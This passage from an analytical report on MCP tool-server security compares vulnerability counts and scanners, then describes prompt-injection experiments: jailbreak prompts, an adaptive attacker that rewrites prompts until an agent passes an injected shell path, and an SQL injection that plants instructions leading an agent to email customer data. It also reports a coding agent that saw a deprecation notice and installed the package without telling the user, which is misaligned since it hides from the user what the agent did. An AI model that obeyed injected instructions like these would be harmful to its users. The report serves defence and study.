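Still, the prediction was fairly safe. SSRF is much older than MCP, and *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) cites the Capital One breach as the standard example of how it can expose cloud credentials. The official registry alone has so many servers that several unrelated teams were likely to make such a familiar mistake. Showing that MCP itself makes SSRF more likely would require comparing tool servers with ordinary web applications built by similar teams.

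Mohiuddin was also looking for this flaw. He had written a scanner, `mcp-safeguard`, that tests a running server with a harmless address, a redirect to a restricted address and a direct request to the metadata service. As of June, he had tried it only on servers built for testing. Researchers with other interests find other flaws, such as the SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data that Akamai reported in servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and an Alibaba database service. The five fixes don't show how common SSRF is, because there is no count of the servers that passed. By contrast, BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and found SSRF in 36.7%, according to *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY*.

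## What vulnerability records and server scans show

BlueRock's figure of 36.7% for SSRF is far higher than other measurements. *Exposed by Design* flagged it on 29 of 414 live servers, or 7%, and Kraishan reported it on just under 1% of the registry servers scanned. The studies covered different servers and probably also had different thresholds for what counts as a flaw.

A study could count calls to functions that can be dangerous, flaws in how a server makes those calls, or paths an attacker can exploit. The folder server's call to `ls` would still be included in the first count after its developer fixed the flaw. A scanner that reports every risky call will list far more servers than a tester who has to demonstrate an attack.

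### Flaws that somebody reported

Shi and colleagues collected flaws that others had already found. In February 2026 they searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" and got 116 entries, of which 35 concerned open-source tool servers. They then read the security issues in 100 popular GitHub projects and found 18 more. That gave them 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

Forty-three of the 53 were taint-style vulnerabilities, including 27 command injections. Of all 53, 40 took effect when an agent called a tool, and 13 while the client was still connecting and registering the tools. These counts can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many servers people examined without finding anything. Command injection may also top the list partly because researchers look for it and choose to report it.

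He and colleagues started from almost the same search, with 119 records, but accepted only 24. They used only CVE records, so they had none of the flaws that Shi and colleagues found in GitHub issues, but they included client applications and development kits. Only 11 of their 24 records concern servers, so the fair comparison is 11 against 35. Even those 11 include Flowise, an agent builder.

The rest of the difference comes from judgements about which records to count. He and colleagues kept a record only if its description explicitly mentioned MCP in an AI context. They then dropped eight records that mentioned MCP only in passing and four with incomplete or unconfirmed details. A terse record that names only a package could fail these tests even if the package is a tool server. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 63 published server CVEs and ran every vulnerable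 version. Their search was later and also covered GitHub's advisories, but 63 is still high enough to suggest that the stricter rules left out real cases.

He and colleagues say their filtering kept every known high-severity case from public advisories, but their 24 records omit at least one: CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in MCP Inspector, the protocol project's official testing tool. The omission is hard to explain, since they call the flaw critical in their own review of earlier work and credit *MCPGuard* (2025) with documenting it.

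The Inspector runs a small proxy on the developer's machine, and the proxy can start a server by running a command. Vulnerable versions did not check who sent requests to the proxy, so a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could make the proxy run any command the attacker chose. The attack involves no agent or prompt injection, so a model that fully resisted prompt injection would not have prevented it. A dataset limited to tool servers would omit this flaw, even though the flaw let attackers run code through an official component.

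He et al. rate 21 of their 24 cases high or critical, but vulnerability records may overstate how severe flaws usually are, because people seldom request a CVE number for a trivial mistake.

### How long repairs take

Maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws in Shi and colleagues' collection. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code, 5.5 functions and 3.3 files, a lot for a type of mistake that can sometimes be fixed in one line. The paper gives no medians, so a few large rewrites may account for much of these averages.

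Of the maintainers' 41 fixes, 19 replaced the risky operation with a safer one, 17 cleaned or checked the input, three removed the feature, and two isolated the server. Four of the 41, or roughly one in ten, left the flaw exploitable.

The average repair took 37 days. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. Maintainers had replied to nine of the 12 reports of these flaws without repairing anything, and had ignored the other three.

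Shi and colleagues measure repair time from the first public report, which leaves out any earlier private work. By this measure, the last fixes to Anthropic's Git server took zero days, although they came months after Cyata's first private report. The measure is useful to people who want to know how long attackers can read about a flaw before a fix exists. It doesn't measure how quickly a publisher responds, so the 37-day average is no reason to call Anthropic's eight-week repair of its extensions slow.

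### Scans of source code

A scan can show what share of the examined servers have flaws. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers, and *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) calls it the first large-scale study of its kind. According to Kraishan, the 2025 study found general vulnerabilities, a category much broader than injection flaws, in 7.2% of the servers, or about 137.

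Hasan and colleagues also reported that about 5% of servers had poisoned tools, whose descriptions contain hidden instructions for the model. *AgentBound* (2025) notes that this figure comes from only 73 servers, so about four had poisoned tools. Poisoning also usually indicates a malicious publisher rather than an honest mistake.

Kraishan's scan of the official registry is more informative because hand checks measured the scanner's errors. The scanner looked for 31 suspicious patterns and gave 11.1% of the 14,353 servers at least one high-severity warning. After removing the expected false alarms, Kraishan estimated the true share at about 7.6%. Most of that share came from missing authentication on servers open to the network.

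Command injection was much rarer. The scanner flagged 152 servers for it, about 1%, but most of those warnings were false. Correcting for them lowers the estimate to 0.18%, or roughly 25 servers.

This estimate could easily be too low. To look for missed flaws, Kraishan read 120 files that had produced no warnings and found two real problems, neither of them a command injection. But the scanner had covered almost 250,000 files. If it had missed a command injection in one file in a thousand, a sample of 120 would include none of those files nearly nine times out of ten. Yet there would be about 250 of them, enough to affect up to 1.7% of the servers, more than nine times the estimate. Kraishan describes the corrected figures as lower bounds and notes that a single person did all the checking.

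Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories using a much stricter standard. They counted a flaw only if a model passed the attacker's value to the vulnerable code and this had an observable effect. They found 106 previously unknown flaws, about one for every 376 repositories. Each flaw is exploitable, at least in a laboratory. However, the total covers only command injection, SSRF and path traversal, and the method works only on servers that the researchers can start.

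*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. Scans can't confirm flaws in abandoned projects that no longer start, so counting them in the total lowers the flaw rate without making any user safer.

Sun and colleagues tested their own tool, VIPER-MCP, on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged clean. It missed 7.7% of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. Cisco's scanner missed 73% of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged a quarter of the clean ones. But 67 of the flawed servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found them. If it caught all of those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or 16%, which is still much better than the other scanners.

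### The 253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers

In October 2026, the news site GBHackers published Divya's *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (2026). The numbers come from *ToFu* (2026), in which Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues ran the servers instead of only reading their code. Their testing program, also called ToFu, sends a tool many hostile arguments and checks how it responds. For example, if a tool is described as staying inside one folder, ToFu tries paths that lead out of it. A language model chooses some of the checks for each tool, but ordinary code determines whether the tool has failed.

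The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 that the researchers tested, which came from a list of 13,875. The researchers had dropped projects with fewer than ten stars and those not written in Python or JavaScript. Many others failed to build, or never completed a tool call because they needed an account. The 43% rate therefore applies to fairly popular servers that a stranger can run without logging in, and can't be generalized to all tool servers.

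ToFu raised 508 alerts. The researchers rejected 103 after checking them by hand and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253. The mix of flaws is very different from the one in Shi and colleagues' records:

| Type of flaw | Reported flaws (Shi and colleagues) | Flaws found by testing (Ananto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 (51%) | 3 (1%) |
| Path traversal | 9 (17%) | 64 (25%) |
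| SSRF | 3 (6%) | 7 (3%) |
| Reflected output | 0 | 115 (45%) |
| Log injection | 0 | 58 (23%) |
| Other | 14 (26%) | 6 (2%) |

With reflected output, a tool returns the attacker's text without escaping it, which is dangerous mainly if a web page later displays that text. With log injection, an attacker adds false lines to a log file. Neither runs code on the host by itself. Of the 253 findings in the headline count, the researchers identified three as command injections, which can let an attacker take over a machine.

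The researchers ran the test three times and got around 430 unverified findings each time, but only 342 findings appeared in all three runs. A server that passes one run may therefore fail the next. When they turned on every check for every tool, they also found 13 real flaws that ToFu's normal settings had missed.

Ananto and colleagues then ran five other tools on the same 273 servers.

| Tool | What it does | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
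|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviews each tool as a code auditor | 119 | 71 |
| ToFu | Sends hostile arguments to running tools | 118 | n/a |
| CodeQL | Searches source code for known weaknesses | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Has an agent use the tools and looks for failures | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP | Traces arguments to sinks in the code | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco's scanner | Checks tool descriptions and compares them with the code | 46 | 23 |

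Individual tools flagged problems in between 17% and 44% of the same 273 servers, and 206 were flagged by at least one tool. Published rates that differ by a factor of two or three may therefore reflect differences between scanners more than differences between servers.

Some of the disagreements are about what counts as a flaw. VIPER-MCP confirmed attacks on 11 servers, but four of those were on tools whose job is to run code that the caller supplies. In one, the model asked an AppleScript tool to run a shell command, and the tool did so. Sun and colleagues say that such tools are not vulnerable, so by their own rule VIPER-MCP should not have counted these attacks. ToFu ran the same AppleScript tool more than 2,000 times and raised no alert.

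In another case, VIPER-MCP missed an SSRF flaw in a server for Directus, a content-management system. It traced an argument to a network request, but its agent tried only a harmless public address and so didn't confirm the flaw. ToFu found it by trying hostile addresses, which shows that a failed attack may only mean the tester tried the wrong value.

### Tests on live servers

For *Exposed by Design*, a single researcher sent test requests to live servers on the internet in July 2026. The automatic tests flagged command injection on 38 of the 414 audited servers. The researcher checked the stronger findings by hand and filed 68 advisories covering all types of flaw. The advisories are firmer evidence because the paper gives no error rate for the automatic tests, but they don't show what share of servers are flawed, since one server can have several flaws.

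The evidence for the 68 also varies in strength. To confirm an SQL injection in a document search server, the researcher sent a condition that matches every row and got back a much larger response than usual, which is fairly direct evidence. The evidence for an SSRF flaw in another server was that a request for the cloud metadata address took 11.9 seconds, against a baseline of 0.3. The paper concludes that the server's cloud credentials were accessible. But a server also responds slowly when it waits for an address that never answers, so the delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect and much weaker evidence that an attacker could have collected anything.

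Most of the paper's other large numbers concern missing authentication rather than injection flaws. It counts 687 tools that can run commands without a login. These tools are meant to run commands, so the fault is the missing login. The paper also reports that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth, a standard login system, and in places treats this as having no authentication at all, although some of those servers used keys or other tokens. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential found 106 of 464, or 23%.

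Of those 464 live servers, 193 were gone three days later. The study also could not include servers that run on a user's own machine, such as Anthropic's desktop extensions.

### Whether official servers are safer

None of these studies compares official servers with community ones. The closest comparison comes from He and colleagues' data, where three of the 11 server records happen to belong to the Git reference server. At face value, this makes official servers look much worse than community ones, because there are only seven current reference servers and many thousands of others.

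But researchers don't choose servers at random. Suppose there are 50 official servers and 10,000 community ones, and one in ten has a flaw in both groups. If researchers examine 80% of the official servers and 2% of the community ones, and find every flaw in the servers they examine, they will report about four flawed official servers and 20 flawed community ones. That is 8% of the official group and 0.2% of the community group, so official servers would appear 40 times as likely to have a flaw even though the true rates are the same.

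Attention can also make official servers look better. Publishers fix the flaws that researchers report, so a later scan of a famous server will find fewer flaws than an earlier one. Kraishan's results may reflect some of this effect, since 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers had a high-severity warning, compared with 11.1% of servers overall. But stars don't indicate official status, and most of those warnings concerned authentication, so the difference is only weak evidence that well-known publishers write safer code.

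Scans may miss many official servers. A connector for a commercial service usually needs an account with that service, and a tester without one can't log in. Ananto and colleagues ran all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a commercial content-management system, and only one succeeded, so ToFu's report of no flaws in that server means very little. Companies that host their own connectors often don't publish the code, and Kraishan had to leave out a third of the registry because no code was available.

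Ananto and colleagues started from a list in which the repository of reference servers appeared 35 times, and they merged those appearances into one entry. That was sensible for their purpose, but in a comparison by publisher, the choice between one entry and 35 could decide the result.

The evidence shows that official servers can have serious flaws, but not whether they have them more or less often than community servers. Anyone confident either way is relying on a general view of vendors, which may be reasonable but which these datasets don't support.

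### A study that could settle it

A better study would define "official" before any testing, for example as a server published by whoever runs the connected service. It would pair each official server with a community server for the same service, in the same programming language and with a similar amount of code. Matching on size matters because Kraishan found that larger servers had considerably higher odds of a serious warning. The two Git servers would make a natural pair, but the study would need several hundred pairs to support a conclusion.

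The testers would need working accounts for every service, so that no server passed just because it refused a login. They would remove the publishers' names from the code and spend the same time on each server. They would also plant known flaws in copies of servers from both groups, to check that the tests missed about as many in each group. A finding would count only if a hostile argument had a harmful effect that the tool's purpose did not call for.

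Testing each server's first release as well as its current one would also be useful. The first release is better evidence of the publisher's own engineering because outside researchers had not yet examined it. The current release is what a new user would install. Comparing the two would give a rough idea of how much outside attention had helped.

The study would have to be large. If 10% of community servers and 5% of official ones had a flaw, a standard calculation shows that the study would need about 430 servers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Command injection alone may be too rare to study this way. At rates near Kraishan's estimate, say 0.2% against 0.1%, each group would need more than 23,000 servers, and the whole official registry had fewer than that in August 2026. The researchers would therefore have to count command injection, path traversal and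 SSRF together, and the result might not hold for each flaw separately.

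## Experiments on whether models pass harmful input to tools

An attacker can exploit the folder server through an agent only if the model copies the odd folder name into a tool call. The model might instead ignore the injected text, refuse, or replace the name with an ordinary one. A model that always did one of these would protect even a badly written server.

### An attack on 130 vulnerable tools

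To test this, Shi and colleagues wrote 792 prompts based on their collection of reported flaws. Each prompt was meant to make an agent trigger a real flaw in a non-malicious server. The prompts covered 130 tools and used ten jailbreak strategies, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. They tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The SpellSmith defence is designed to change what the model sends without changing the server's code. It uses a tool's name, description and input schema to estimate what an attacker could do with the tool, then adds a warning to the description about which arguments an attacker might control and which patterns the model should reject. Just before a call, the model must also check its plan against the user's request, and it can revise or drop the call.

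The researchers measured success in two ways. The trial-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The case-level rate is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The percentages are consistent with each prompt counting as one case.

| Warning in the tool description | Trials, no review | Cases, no review | Trials, with review | Cases, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
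| None | 56.61% | 63.89% | 2.19% | 3.16% |
| Generic warning about injection flaws | 21.63% | 28.41% | 0.67% | 1.52% |
| Deliberately wrong warning | 9.89% | 12.75% | 0.17% | 0.51% |
| Warning specific to the tool's risks | 6.69% | 9.09% | 0.04% | 0.13% |

Without a defence, more than half of the attempts worked. The review alone cut the success rate to 2.19%, lower than any other single step, including the warnings.

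The 0.04% figure is less precise than it looks. Shi and colleagues don't state how often they ran each prompt, but all eight trial-level percentages fit three runs per prompt, or 2,376 attempts per setting. If so, 0.04% is a single success, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.23%.

### Why a wrong warning worked

The wrong warning described a flaw that the tool didn't have. For example, a tool with a command injection flaw might carry a warning about database queries. The wrong warning still worked much better than the generic one, which suggests that warnings don't help only by telling the model what to look for.

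More likely, a detailed warning makes the model more cautious about everything. The wrong warning lowered the success rate by 47 percentage points and the correct one by 50, so the warning's accuracy accounted for only about three points. With the review switched on, the difference was probably four successes versus one, which could easily be chance.

This is useful to anyone who can't see a server's code, because a warning written from the tool's description can apparently help even when it is wrong. But an overcautious model could also refuse honest requests that look odd, such as one involving a folder called `Mum's "best" photos` or one to search some code for semicolons. Shi and colleagues didn't measure this. They report results only for attack prompts, so a model that refused every call would have scored a perfect 0%.

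The results also include no test in which an attacker studied the warnings and the review and then rewrote the prompts to get past them, although the paper's introduction mentions adversarial evaluations. The 0.04% result therefore applies to a fixed set of prompts, most of which an attacker would discard after seeing them fail.

Shi and colleagues' prompts came from the user's side of the conversation, whereas in Koi's attack on the Chrome extension the user asked an honest question and a web page supplied the bad address. Models may treat the two very differently. In the benchmark *LivePI* (2026), injections in a group chat succeeded against every model, while those in emails succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. *LivePI* reports that the agent software had labelled group members' messages as coming from the user but gave tool results a separate label. GPT-4o might therefore have followed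 instructions from a web page less often than it followed Shi and colleagues' prompts. The review step might also have worked better, since the attacker's call would have been easier to spot next to an honest request.

### How agents changed the attacker's text

Sun and colleagues tested a more persistent attacker, a program called VIPER-MCP that rewrites its prompt after a failure and tries again. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, VIPER-MCP missed only ten of the 130 servers with known flaws. The researchers attribute those misses to types of flaw that the program doesn't check for, such as SQL injection, rather than to resistance from the model.

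The agents resisted at first. One was using `context-sync`, a server whose Git tool pasted a file path into a shell command. The agent began by replacing the attacker's path with an ordinary one. In later rounds it escaped the quotation marks in the attacker's path, which made the path harmless. By the seventh round it had passed the path on unchanged, and in the eighth the injected command had a visible effect.

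The agent was correcting what looked like a badly formed file name, which happened to block the attack. This helps against a careless attacker, but a differently worded prompt was enough to stop the correction.

Sun and colleagues also compared five models as the agent, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack prompts, the program triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, whichever model was the agent. The count was 83 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. When asked to write the prompts instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused so often that the program succeeded on at most two servers. A model's refusal to help an attacker therefore seems to be poor evidence that it will stop a harmful argument from reaching a tool.

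These prompts, too, could come straight from a user's chat. At least one demonstration has used the indirect route against an honest server. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how the security firm Snyk used prompt injection to reach a command injection flaw (CVE-2025-5277) in `aws-mcp-server`, which runs command-line instructions for Amazon's cloud. This demonstration shows that the attack can work, but doesn't measure how often it would.

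### Injection rates for current models

Most of the figures for indirect injection come from broader benchmarks, in which researchers hide an instruction in material that the agent reads and check whether the agent carries it out. The tools in these tests usually work as intended, so the results show whether a model obeys the attacker, not whether it would also copy a strange string unchanged. The rates could therefore be too high as estimates for the folder server. They could also be too low, because the hidden instruction in many benchmarks is plainly harmful, such as leaking private data, whereas opening a map looks innocent.

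The largest public test was a contest with 464 participants, who made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, built a benchmark from attacks that worked in its contests and transferred well between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In the scenarios that involved tool use, the rate was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. The best model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most other developers' models were between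 24% and 53%.

Newer models from other companies have narrowed that gap. Gray Swan now publishes its results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of a successful injection across 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A company that switches to an open model, perhaps to keep its data in-house, could therefore expose an unchanged tool server to far more harmful arguments.

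*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for the model's robustness to indirect injection. The score presumably means that about three attacks in 100 succeeded.

Other benchmarks report higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026), which also places injections in files and tool outputs, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, and it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, which would give users little reason to look for a compromise.

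An approval window may not help much either. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent applications against malicious servers, which is mostly a separate problem. But they noticed that users of Claude Desktop and Cline had to scroll sideways to see a long argument in full. The command in Koi's attack was at the end of a long address, so users might not see it before approving the call.

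Small differences between these rates mean little because the rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. For example, Anthropic's September results cover nine scenarios and 670 attacks that its previous report did not, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% rate. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a very good score on one of them may no longer be informative.

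### Attackers who learn from failure

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and its own results support this. Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then let it attempt each of the same scenarios 200 times. Some runs included a detector that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

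| Attacker | Detector | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

On the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts at a coding scenario had a 0.3% chance of success. Anthropic fairly describes the Shade tests as permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they attack. But the contrast between the two tests shows that a low success rate for known attacks guarantees little against an attacker who can practise.

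Every successful attack in these coding tests went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic's system hands a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it as related to hacking, so the model writing a tool's arguments may not be the one the user selected. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and none of the attacks it handled succeeded. But the classifier doesn't choose requests at random, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier ones.

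Shade's results are not a fair way to rank companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade on 85 recorded agent tasks and cautions that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models. Another company's models might do worse if the attacker had been trained against them.

### A thousand attempts at 0.04%

Even Shi and colleagues' best result leaves an attacker a reasonable chance if attempts are cheap. Suppose each one succeeds independently with probability 0.0004:

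```
one attempt fails:           1 - 0.0004  = 0.9996
1,000 attempts all fail:     0.9996^1000 ≈ 0.67
at least one succeeds:       1 - 0.67    ≈ 0.33
```

The chance of at least one success is about 33% after 1,000 attempts and reaches 50% after roughly 1,730. A thousand attempts needn't take much work, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for people's agents to summarise it. These figures depend heavily on the success rate per attempt, and a single success gives only a very rough estimate of that rate. If the rate were 0.001%, the chance after 1,000 attempts would be 1%, and if it were 0.23%, the chance would be 90%.

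The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In Shi and colleagues' test without defenses, 56.61% of trials succeeded. If repeated trials of a prompt had been independent, 81% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in two trials, and 92% in three. Only 63.89% of prompts actually succeeded at least once, so most prompts must have worked nearly every time or not at all.

Shade's results have the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken every scenario, but nine of the 40 were never broken. An attacker who keeps resending a failed prompt will usually succeed less often than if the attempts were independent.

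Dependence can also make a successful attack much worse. Suppose a thousand people use the same agent and receive the same email, and each faces a 0.04% risk. The expected number of victims is 0.4. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one victim, and usually only one. If the model always reacts to that email in the same way, there is a 0.04% chance that all thousand people become victims, and otherwise nobody does.

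An attacker can improve on those odds by testing emails on their own copy of the agent and sending only one that works. The 0.04% would then be too low an estimate of the risk, because it is an average over prompts, most of which the attacker has discarded.

### Why a low rate is not a repair

If the folder server runs `ls` without a shell, it returns an error every time the model passes on the attacker's folder name, so that payload never succeeds, however persuasive the email is. The server would also correctly list a folder named `Mum's "best" photos`, which a model trained to distrust quotation marks might not request.

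A cautious model is worth having as a filter because, unlike a repair, it may block attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet or on servers whose code the user can't change. But this protection can weaken when a vendor replaces the model or a classifier routes the request to an older one, and it doesn't apply when an attacker can send the argument directly to the server.

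## Whether fixes reach installed servers

Repairing the folder server's code protects only the people who run the repaired copy. In Shi and colleagues' data, repairs took 37 days on average, measured until the maintainers changed the code. Users can stay exposed for much longer, because someone still has to publish the repaired version and each user's machine has to fetch it. For some official servers, nobody publishes new versions any more.

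### Agents that install archived servers

In November 2026, security researchers at Glow Labs reported on transcripts of real AI coding sessions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* gives the example of a developer who told an agent to "set up a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent chose Anthropic's old GitHub reference server, which the maintainers had archived.

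Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one that its publisher tells people to stop using. In 98% of these sessions, the package's name apparently came from what the model had learned in training. In the other 2%, users had named the old package themselves. These percentages don't show how often agents choose deprecated servers, because the sample excluded sessions in which they didn't. The 98% figure could be the same whether agents picked a deprecated server in 1% of all setup sessions or in half of them.

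Help Net Security doesn't give the number of sessions, but it reports the same pattern in five products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The problem therefore isn't limited to one vendor.

The archived servers were among the first MCP servers, and plenty of older text recommends them. Even the maintainers' sample configuration still included two of them in April 2026. Training data for newer models will include newer text, but it will probably still contain the old tutorials.

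Looking up a package before installing it doesn't always help. In one session, the agent checked npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and saw a message that the package was deprecated. According to Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, the agent installed it anyway without telling the user.

### The Puppeteer flaw and 17.3 million downloads

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the archived reference servers. The most serious is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who steers the model through prompt injection can make the server start another program instead of the browser, and so run commands on the host. The user has approved only web browsing, but the agent's application applies that approval to the attacker's call too.

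The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope, replying that they had archived the server in May 2025 and that no fix would come from that repository. The archive's front page, copied in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, likewise states that the servers will get no security updates and that people use them at their own risk. It refers readers to the active repository for production use, though the servers there aren't meant for production either.

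The maintainers also said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated. Its npm page, Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer*, has a deprecation notice, which they may have added after replying. The notice is only a warning, so npx, which downloads and starts npm packages, will still install the server. Help Net Security reports no known attacks through the flaw.

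Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, or roughly 250,000 a week. npm advises people to treat download counts as a rough guide to popularity, not as a number of users. Its *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every package file it delivers, including those it sends to automated build servers, mirrors and robots that download everything for analysis. A build server that starts from a blank machine can add a download with every run, while someone who starts the tool server every day from a copy on their own laptop may add only one.

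The 17.3 million total also combines downloads of packages with different flaws. The GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week, while the Puppeteer server's npm page shows 14,435, so most of the total probably came from packages other than the one with the worst flaw. The total is still good evidence that people and machines continue to download the archived servers, five of which are among npm's top 100 MCP packages.

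npm's rules don't let the owners remove these packages. An owner can remove a package only if it has a single owner, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has no other public packages depending on it. The GitHub server has six owners, so it doesn't qualify. The rule is sensible because a sudden removal would break other people's software, but it makes the abandoned packages with the most downloads the hardest to withdraw. npm itself removes malware, but Cohen found no case of it removing a package because of a vulnerability.

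Cohen thinks the makers of coding agents could refuse to install deprecated servers, though each company would have to do so separately. He thinks only a fix by the packages' owners would protect people who keep using these servers.

### A repair that never became a release

The maintainers of the archived Postgres server had already written a fix for its flaw. The server was supposed to let an agent read a database without changing it, so it ran the model's query inside a read-only transaction and then cancelled the transaction. But it accepted several statements in one query. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that a query could begin with `COMMIT`, which ends the transaction, and continue with a statement that changes or deletes data. The fix makes the database treat the query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one command.

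A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April, Datadog sent the patch to Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own copy of the server. Zed released a fixed version the same day.

Anthropic repaired the source code and archived the server on 29 May, but it did not publish the repaired code to npm or to Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software images. In August, the flawed npm package was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week. An audit of the latest source code would not have found the flaw, but the official package still contained it, so Zed's unofficial copy was the safer choice.

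### Copies of the SQLite server

Copies can also preserve a flaw. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database program. The server pasted input straight into database queries. Trend Micro's example involves a company that stores customer support tickets in the database:

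1. An attacker submits a ticket through the company's web form. Its text ends the entry early and adds a second ticket, already marked "open".
2. The company checks pending tickets for prompt injection, but the second ticket skips that check because it is already open.
3. An agent that handles open tickets reads the second one and follows the instructions in it. It emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

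In the folder server, prompt injection supplies the harmful argument that exploits the injection flaw. Here the SQL injection comes first and puts the harmful prompt where a more powerful agent will read it.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, two weeks after the maintainers archived the server. Anthropic answered that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope, and it planned no patch. By then, people had copied the code more than 5,000 times. A copy on GitHub is a separate project, so its owner would have to apply any patch made to the original. With no patch, each owner has to learn of the flaw and fix it independently.

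At least one developer has fixed their copy of the SQLite server. In *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, the developer describes a September 2025 release that passes values separately from the query. They had also added tests for SQL injection because of the news about the original server.

The figure of 5,000 copies is a poor measure of how many flawed servers are in use. The reference servers shared a repository, so anyone who copied it to get a different server probably got the SQLite code as well, and many copies may never have been run. The figure could also miss developers who pasted the code into internal connectors, since doing so would not have created a public copy. Trend Micro thinks many copies are likely in production but gives no count. It adds that Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as unsuitable for production.

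### Official names without maintenance

The Puppeteer and Postgres packages still have the `@modelcontextprotocol` prefix, which only the project's own account holders can use on npm, so it keeps out impostors as reliably as before. But one reason to choose an official server over an equally unfamiliar community one was that its publisher could be expected to fix flaws. That stopped being true of these two servers when the maintainers archived them. A company that approved the Postgres server in early 2025 because it was official would need to reconsider, even though nothing in its own configuration had changed.

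Google deprecated its coding agent Gemini CLI instead of patching a serious flaw in it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Before relying on an official name, a buyer should check whether the publisher still releases security fixes for that product.

### One pinned release with 15 sets of packages

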